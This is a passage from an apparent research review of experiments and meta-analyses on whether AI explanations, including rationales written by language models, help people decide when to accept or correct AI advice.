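A person who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its prediction scores 1. Scores did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one, and relabelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. In a pilot for this experiment, people who had seen the model's two weights started making first guesses close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. They had apparently picked up its pricing rule, presumably including the unrealistic value it put on bathrooms.

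### Explanations that improved decisions

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, a task where the AI's answers can be easy to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI named the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people did in pilot tests (83.5%), and explained its answer by drawing a line along the route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall. Participants could therefore see evidence against each wrong answer, unlike in the law questions, where wrong answers came with arguments supporting them.

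The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without the line, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It made no difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. People were also more accurate in the largest mazes when they had the line, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

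Further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. In one version, participants read the route as a string of words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it themselves. In others, the route was drawn as a line that stopped at the wall or turned blue after crossing it. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced overreliance more. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance. Participants put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to read.

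This is strong evidence that explanations *can* reduce overreliance, because the team randomised the conditions and derived its predictions from a theory beforehand. However, the set-up favoured explanations, because the researchers drew the routes themselves and made every error visible.

Explanations may also help people judge their own reliability. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments in which people chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. They could not see the AI's answer before choosing, so they had to judge whether they were likely to get the case wrong. The researchers call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In their example, a loan officer learns that the AI gives considerable weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought less relevant.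 She begins to doubt her judgment of new clients and passes more of them to the AI.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each priced four apartments. A price within 10% of the listing price counted as a success. Before starting, about half the agents saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's estimates on average.

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
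| Their actual success rate | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The difference in actual success could be due to chance, but the drop in confidence was significant. The agents who saw the charts were still far too confident.

The error was smaller partly because agents with charts handed more apartments to the AI, a much better predictor. Without charts, the average error was €477,712 on apartments the agents kept and €130,366 on those they handed over. If they had handed over 54% instead of 41% and nothing else had changed, the overall error would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement came from lower errors on both the kept and the handed-over apartments, which suggests that agents with charts were better at choosing which to keep. However, each agent priced only four apartments,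 and a few expensive ones can sway an average in euros. The agents would have done even better by handing over every apartment, since the AI's average error on its own was €113,524.

The charts apparently did not teach the agents to price apartments. Each agent also had to assign one apartment to themselves or the AI before seeing its details, and the charts made no difference to their errors on the apartments they kept. The charts also did not help agents guess what the AI would predict. The New York experiment found the reverse, as visible weights helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting it.

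The second experiment used peer-to-peer loans, half of which had ended in default. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analysed results from the 152 who paid attention. The charts reduced the gap between expected and actual performance from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2 and increased the share of loans handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%. Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that people tended to get wrong, but also by 3.6 points on loans they tended to get right, so it became only a slightly better guide to which loans to keep.

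Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own. That comparison was not randomised, so it is only suggestive. Participants in both experiments also started out overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence might have helped. The same charts could harm people who are already underconfident.

### Answering before the advice appears

If people don't engage with explanations, an interface can make them think in other ways. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several kinds of cognitive forcing, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion, letting them choose whether to see it, or having them answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, they also made people accept fewer right answers, and people did best with the designs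 they liked and trusted least. Cognitive forcing therefore raised the recovery rate and lowered the agreement rate, while explanations of beer reviews and law questions had the opposite effect. Whether cognitive forcing helps overall depends, again, on how often the AI is wrong.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, could not confirm the benefit of answering before seeing an AI's prediction. They asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw its prediction immediately and others gave their own answer first. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three most relevant facts about the student. Among the 298 people analyzed, those who answered first accepted more wrong recommendations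 (p = .001), whether or not they saw explanations.

The researchers suggest that people who had spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's view afterwards. A hard first attempt may also show people how little they know, much as the charts did for the estate agents. The finding needs replicating because it rests on the same four wrong recommendations for every participant, and participants earned £3 however well they did.

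Earlier results don't settle whether answering first helps. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first, and another in which answering first improved joint accuracy. In the third New York experiment, showing the model's weights no longer did harm once people had made their own estimates, but everyone answered first, so there was no comparison group. People there also priced all 12 apartments before they saw the model, while people in the student task alternated between giving their own answer and seeing advice. Answering first probably makes people look harder at the case, but how they use the advice afterwards seems to vary by task.

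In the student experiment, reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (0.25). Among people who answered first, trust was higher with explanations than without (3.34 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale), but among the others it was lower (3.09 versus 3.25). Explanations had no significant effect on how often either group followed the AI.

### Lay participants, low stakes and planted errors

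Apart from the estate agents and the finance workers, the participants in these experiments were mostly crowd workers with no special knowledge of the task. They typically spent 13 to 20 minutes on it and earned a few dollars, and in several studies their pay did not depend on their answers. In the maze experiments, overreliance fell when right answers paid more, which suggests that studies with flat pay may exaggerate how readily people accept wrong advice when a mistake has consequences for them. Experience does not guarantee good judgment, however. The estate agents, who price apartments for a living, overestimated their success rate by 43 points when they did so without the charts.

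Short sessions also give participants little time to learn where a system is weak, and helping people learn this may be the best use of explanations. Some experiments were designed in ways that prevented such learning. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over short, medium and long routes so that participants would not notice a pattern. Spillner and colleagues chose their AI's errors at random and acknowledge that their explanations could not have revealed a systematic weakness.

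The researchers also set how often the AI was wrong, which was on 16% of the reviews, 20% of the mazes, 27% of the students and half of the cars. They had practical reasons for making errors this common. Ordinary models can predict the student outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, and if Matschak and colleagues had used their 98% accurate car classifier unchanged, about four in five participants would have seen no error in 12 cars. But people who find that half the recommendations are wrong have good reason to check them all, and the car experiment did not test whether they would still check after 49 correct ones in a row.

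## Meta-analyses of explanations and decision accuracy

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so it can detect effects that a single experiment would miss. Researchers combine tests scored in different ways by converting each result to a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

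### Explanations against AI-only support

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), the earliest synthesis, covered nine articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no detectable effect. Nine articles may not have been enough to detect a small benefit.

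*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) tripled the number of articles to 27, which reported 33 studies. Haag included only experiments that scored each decision as right or wrong and gave each participant one kind of support, since people who try several kinds may carry over what they learn. Haag also excluded studies that asked people to predict the AI's output.

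People who had AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no support. The effect was 0.52, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.28 to 0.76. But that effect includes the benefit of the AI's advice itself. The effect was 0.09 when people who had advice with explanations were compared with people who had AI advice alone, in data from 7,706 participants. If people's scores typically differ by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means less than one extra right decision in 100.

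| Effect of explanations compared with AI-only support | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

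Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a checklist designed for randomised trials. Papers often did not say how researchers had assigned people to groups, and researchers often dropped participants after assigning them. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits from explanations, and the differences between the three risk levels were significant (p = 0.02). The estimate for the middle level is hard to interpret because Haag calls it significant but gives an interval that includes zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). The true average benefit is therefore probably smaller than 0.09 and could be zero.

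The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), but the types may still differ in how well they work, since the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The categories are also broad. Haag groups the short rules from Alufaisan and colleagues' experiments with counterfactuals, while acknowledging that such rules are their logical opposite. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type can help with one task and hinder another. Fok and Weld's theory of verification implies something similar.

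Results varied between studies. For example, explanations improved decisions about which mushrooms were safe to eat but sometimes worsened decisions about which borrowers to invest in. A few unusual results caused most of this variation. When Haag removed five of them, the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect barely changed (0.10). Removing outliers always makes the remaining studies look more alike, but the result counts against the idea that the small average combines many large benefits with many large harms.

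The formula for accuracy implies that even this small gain could come entirely from people accepting more advice from an AI that is better than they are. Agreement and recovery rates would show whether it does, but the meta-analysis pools only overall accuracy. Haag also could not check whether the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because most studies did not report the necessary measures or differed too little from one another.

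### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied the stricter standard of human–AI synergy, comparing people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

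On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (0.64). Based only on the performance the researchers measured, letting the stronger of the two work alone would usually have been better.

Synergy averaged −0.25 in the 142 results with explanations and −0.21 in the 228 without, which is not a significant difference. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI share and how they divide the work. Their comparison is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because they compared results across experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment. But both analyses found that explanations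 made little difference on average.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered far more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

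| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may have little effect because they don't supply the knowledge people need to evaluate them.

These averages cover only the set-ups that researchers chose to test. In more than 95% of them, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job. The averages are also little help in judging rare, expensive errors. A bank might keep a person in the process to catch those errors even if overall accuracy fell slightly.

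Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate rationales written by language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) extended the work to generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Overall, as in the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35), though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments.

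People working with an AI showed larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the difference, because the comparison is between different experiments and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The gains are also measured against having no AI, so an experiment with a better AI would show a larger gain whether or not its explanations helped.

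### The feedback hypothesis

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that explanations may have failed because participants had little chance to learn how to use them. They coded the same 74 studies for features that help people learn, above all outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they decide. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

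The table shows their estimates of synergy, with 95% intervals.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Synergy was clearly negative in studies where people had explanations but no feedback. When they had both, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. Among studies with explanations, the estimated probability that synergy was higher with feedback was 97%. Among studies without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

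The idea is plausible, since people can hardly learn where a system tends to fail without finding out when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues also found three studies with data on individual cases, in which participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time when they had informative signals to learn from. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, so they may understate how well people did by the end.

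But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the pattern is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues' counts also imply 172 results with explanations, 30 more than in the original meta-analysis, even though they reused its coding for that part.

The papers that combined explanations with feedback include those by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which people and AI were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues tried to rule out other causes like this by adding the original study characteristics to their model one at a time, and the direction of the results held. However, the relevant characteristic records only whether people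 or the AI were more accurate alone, not how close they were.

These two papers also test part of the hypothesis more directly, because the researchers assigned explanations at random while participants received feedback. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI-only condition in either paper, although they did help people catch the AI's errors on the book reviews. Feedback may still make explanations more useful, but it doesn't guarantee that they help. Berger and colleagues' statement that explanations increase synergy *only* when people can learn from feedback is stronger than their data support.

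Even if the hypothesis is right, some workplaces can't supply the feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback hampers learning. A loan officer may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid.

### Experiments that leave the best answer undefined

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best response from the information provided. She would need to know her options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score her, and be able to work out how likely each outcome is given what she sees.

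Their main example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI correctly labels 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time flights. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right 80% of the time, and participants should not book. If only one flight in 20 is late, the same prediction is right about 17% of the time, and they should book. The AI also displays its confidence, but the instructions don't make clear whether that number is already adjusted for which prediction the AI made.

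Hullman and colleagues discuss an imaginary study in which people who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that the participants could not have known the best policy, so the result can't show that participants departed from it. In a sample of real experiments on AI-assisted decisions, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from 39. Only 10 of these (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best policy in at least one condition.

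The objection probably also applies to many of the studies pooled by Haag and by Vaccaro and colleagues, since this sample covers the same kind of research, though it was not chosen to match theirs. The pooled figures can still be accurate descriptions of what those studies found. When researchers assign explanations at random, a difference in accuracy between the groups is still an effect of the explanations under those instructions. Many real users are also unsure how often an AI errs or which mistakes matter most, so an experiment that leaves these unspecified may resemble their situation fairly well.

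The objection limits what anyone can infer from an effect as small as 0.09. The explanations may have contained useful information that people failed to use, or almost none. Participants may also have misjudged how common each outcome was, or pursued different goals because nobody had told them how the researchers would score their answers. Such differences can widen the spread of scores. Since the standardised effect is a difference divided by that spread, a real benefit can then look smaller. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate the best score anyone could achieve with the information provided and compare participants' scores with it. Without that benchmark, pooling more studies makes the average more precise but does not show why it is low.

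The objection also suggests that the feedback results might have little to do with explanations, and that feedback might help mainly by making up for incomplete instructions. People who see the right answer after each case gradually learn how common each outcome is and how often the AI errs, which many experiments don't tell them. An experiment could test this idea by telling everyone both facts at the start and then assigning feedback and explanations at random. It would need many more than 30 cases per person, because people learn little from any single outcome.

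## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Bansal and colleagues had to prepare the explanations for their law questions by hand. A language model can now write a fluent rationale for any of its answers in seconds, and it usually does so even if the user doesn't ask.

A rationale, unlike a bar chart of feature weights, can state facts that the reader didn't know, such as the population of Brazil, so Guo, Ustun and Hullman's proof about ideal reasoners does not cover rationales. But those facts may be false, and the model writes just as smoothly in support of a wrong answer. Readers may also assume that a rationale describes how the model reached its answer, which it need not do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many of them made this assumption, especially those who knew little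 about language models.

### Wrong answers without a rationale

People often accept an AI's wrong answer even when it comes without an argument. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model was almost always wrong. It gave brief answers, and participants could always say "I don't know".

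In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the model. When people were not paid for accuracy, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right without it. In the one experiment where researchers measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

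In the other experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so slightly less often than unpaid participants, and those with AI got more answers right. But those with AI still rarely said "I don't know". In one of these experiments, paid participants gave that response 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. Only 16% of the AI group's answers were right, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

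Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Stronger models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions, so someone used to such models had reason to expect a decent answer. The experiments are more useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of explanations. If a short, unsupported answer stops most people from admitting ignorance, adding a rationale can't make matters much worse on questions like these, though it could make them better.

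### What the rationale adds

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, for example whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. An AI called Theta answered all eight and got half right, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some answers came with a rationale, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers produced the rationales by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

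| What came with the answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Rationales on their own raised the agreement rate by 11 points and lowered the recovery rate by nearly five. Sceptics predict this pattern if people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence. Rationales also made people more confident and less inclined to ask more questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, adding a rationale cut the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

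Length alone may account for part of this effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate from a language model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the exam questions were too hard for most participants to judge from their own knowledge. People overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as Koch (2026) notes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*.

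Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates of how likely a model's answer was to be correct with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that answer. They call the difference between the two the calibration gap. The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, and the researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. Both gaps narrowed when explanations opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, expressing doubt when confidence was low.

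These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. The researchers also picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The size of the overestimate is therefore a poor guide to how people judge current models. The effect of length is more likely to hold for newer models, since it depends on how people read.

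People who work with a language model can misjudge their own results too. Koch describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people worked on law-school logic questions. Those who used a language model scored about three points above the norm, but they overestimated their scores by about four points on average.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that rationales did not improve accuracy on one task but greatly improved it on another. Their first task used visual puzzles in which the solver picks the panel that completes a patterned grid.

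In the first of three studies, 27 master's students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. The explanation was a rationale in one half of the session and a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the model most in the other. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though their answers had not improved. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations on accuracy.

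The second study had 100 students in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The third study had 80 students in four groups and used questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was again right on six of ten. The table shows selected groups from the puzzle study and all four from the law study.

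| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | Rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
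| Law questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The recovery rate on the puzzles was 16.2% with rationales (13 of 80 decisions about wrong AI answers) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80). These are small samples, and a test across all four AI groups gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. Cohen and colleagues therefore can't claim that the formats differ, but they can't rule out a large difference either.

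The comparison is also weak because the rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The researchers also selected puzzles for each group so that the AI would be right on exactly six. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

Students did not make full use of the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on that group's data. It accepted the AI's answer when the probability of the AI's top option was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students did.

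On the law questions, rationales raised both rates. The accuracy formula gives

$$0.6 \times 0.892 + 0.4 \times 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725$$

Students with rationales scored 72.5%, 24 points more than the group that saw only the AI's answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. If the rationales had merely made the AI seem competent, the recovery rate should have fallen. Students with rationales also beat the AI, which scored 60% on its own. Cohen and colleagues had no group working on the law questions without AI, so they did not strictly demonstrate synergy. However, unaided students probably would not have scored above 72.5%, since those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%.

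Even in this group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. If both rates stayed the same, people would be more accurate than the AI only when it was right less than about 81% of the time. The researchers had checked ChatGPT's answers beforehand and chosen a set of difficult questions, four of which it got wrong, so the result might not hold for a model that rarely fails.

The accuracy result is large and statistically significant (p < .001 against every other group), but it comes from only 20 people per group and ten questions. The evidence on recovery is weaker because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

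### Why the same kind of help worked on only one task

Cohen and colleagues think that written explanations may have suited the law questions better than the puzzles, because the law questions are already arguments in words. The puzzles are about shapes and positions, so a student has to turn a verbal rationale back into a picture before checking it. The models also differed in ability. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes in a puzzle, so the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions, whereas the law rationales came from the newer ChatGPT-5. Probabilities were less useful on the law questions because ChatGPT often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

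Another possible reason, which may matter more, is that the researchers gave the models different instructions. They asked Claude to explain the option it thought best for each puzzle, but asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on every option for the law questions. A student who doubted the chosen answer could read the explanations of the others and compare them. Fok and Weld's example of the maze with three exits works the same way.

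This could also explain why the result differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations did not improve overall accuracy on such questions. Cohen and colleagues reused that team's expert explanations, and students who saw them did much worse than students who saw ChatGPT's rationales. The language model may explain better than the expert, but the two kinds of explanation may also have differed in how many options they covered, and Cohen and colleagues did not vary this separately. An experiment could test this by giving one group a rationale for the chosen option and another group rationales for all the options, with the same model writing them all.

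### Checking a rationale

A reader can check a rationale for consistency without any outside knowledge. Three of the 12 rationales that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People usually accepted a wrong answer even when its rationale contradicted itself, but they rejected it more often (30.3% of the time) than when the rationale was consistent (16.7%). The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for some other reason.

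Sources let people check an answer more thoroughly. In the same experiment, providing them raised the agreement rate, and it also raised the recovery rate when there was no rationale. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful people clicked. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones could make an answer look better supported than it is.

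Adding a rationale to the sources brought the recovery rate back down from 31.8% to 23.1% and raised the agreement rate from 73.4% to 79.9%. By the accuracy formula, sources alone give more accurate decisions only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For a system that is usually right, showing both would be better, though people would miss more of its errors.

Putting the evidence on the same screen should help if people skip links because opening them is a nuisance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, using a fact-checking task with 208 crowd workers. A language model judged eight claims true or false, got four right, and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or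 uncertain, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened a document. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change how often they used the verdict. Participants used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they were given a rationale, compared with 35.5% without an explanation.

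Warren and colleagues conclude that rationales need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. That fits their results, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. Participants who didn't know whether a claim was true could also choose "Do more research", an option that Kim and colleagues' participants did not have. The two studies' figures for overreliance are therefore not directly comparable.

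Participants who were given explanations were less likely to read everything. Without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Some people apparently relied on the explanation instead of the evidence. This did no detectable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised particular passages, which made misreadings easier to notice. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Such errors would be harder to catch if the documents were longer or the explanation picked only the favourable passages.

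### Explanations that point to the question

A question with enough detail can itself serve as evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players were more skilled and motivated than typical crowd workers, and they could talk to each other.

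The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% that a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs' answers. This is clear human–AI synergy, which the question writers had aimed for by combining clues that are hard for people with clues that are hard for AI.

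Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon a wrong answer 12% more often. In one round, the first AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation, which cited the wording of the question, and switched to its answer, which was correct.

But players did not always respond to the features that predicted a correct answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and checked which ones predicted that an answer was right and which ones predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question were good signs that the answer was right. Players' choices were more closely linked to whether the explanation included quotations and how similar its wording was to the question's. Grounding in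 the evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. A model could presumably learn to include quotations without reasoning any better, and players would then be relying on a poor sign of whether its answers were right.

Gor and colleagues acknowledge that these observations cannot establish causes. For example, an AI may cite clues more precisely on questions that are easy for it. By the players' own account, explanations also had little influence. When teams revised an answer, an observer attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between AIs and only 4.4% to an explanation. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team usually failed to switch.

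Teams did become better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. They picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later, after they had seen which AIs tended to be right. This fits Berger and colleagues' view that people need feedback to learn how to use AI, although there was no comparison group without feedback.

### Supporting and opposing explanations

All these explanations appeared regardless of how much the person trusted the AI. A rationale that makes people more likely to accept the AI's answer could help someone who trusts the AI too little, and an argument against the answer could help someone who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written descriptions.

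Each participant worked through 30 cases. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without explanations, these ratings predicted what people did next. When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis and was wrong, doctors with high trust switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. When the AI disagreed and was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for other doctors.

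People in the groups with timed explanations saw three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer when their trust was 4 or below, and an explanation of why the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI's answers to control its accuracy. In a final test, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and half of them got the timed explanations. The figures cover cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

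| | No explanations | Timed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped less when they appeared every time, and supporting explanations shown on every case made doctors' decisions less accurate. This suggests that explanations can improve or worsen reliance, and that accepting more of the AI's advice helps mainly when people would otherwise reject too much of it.

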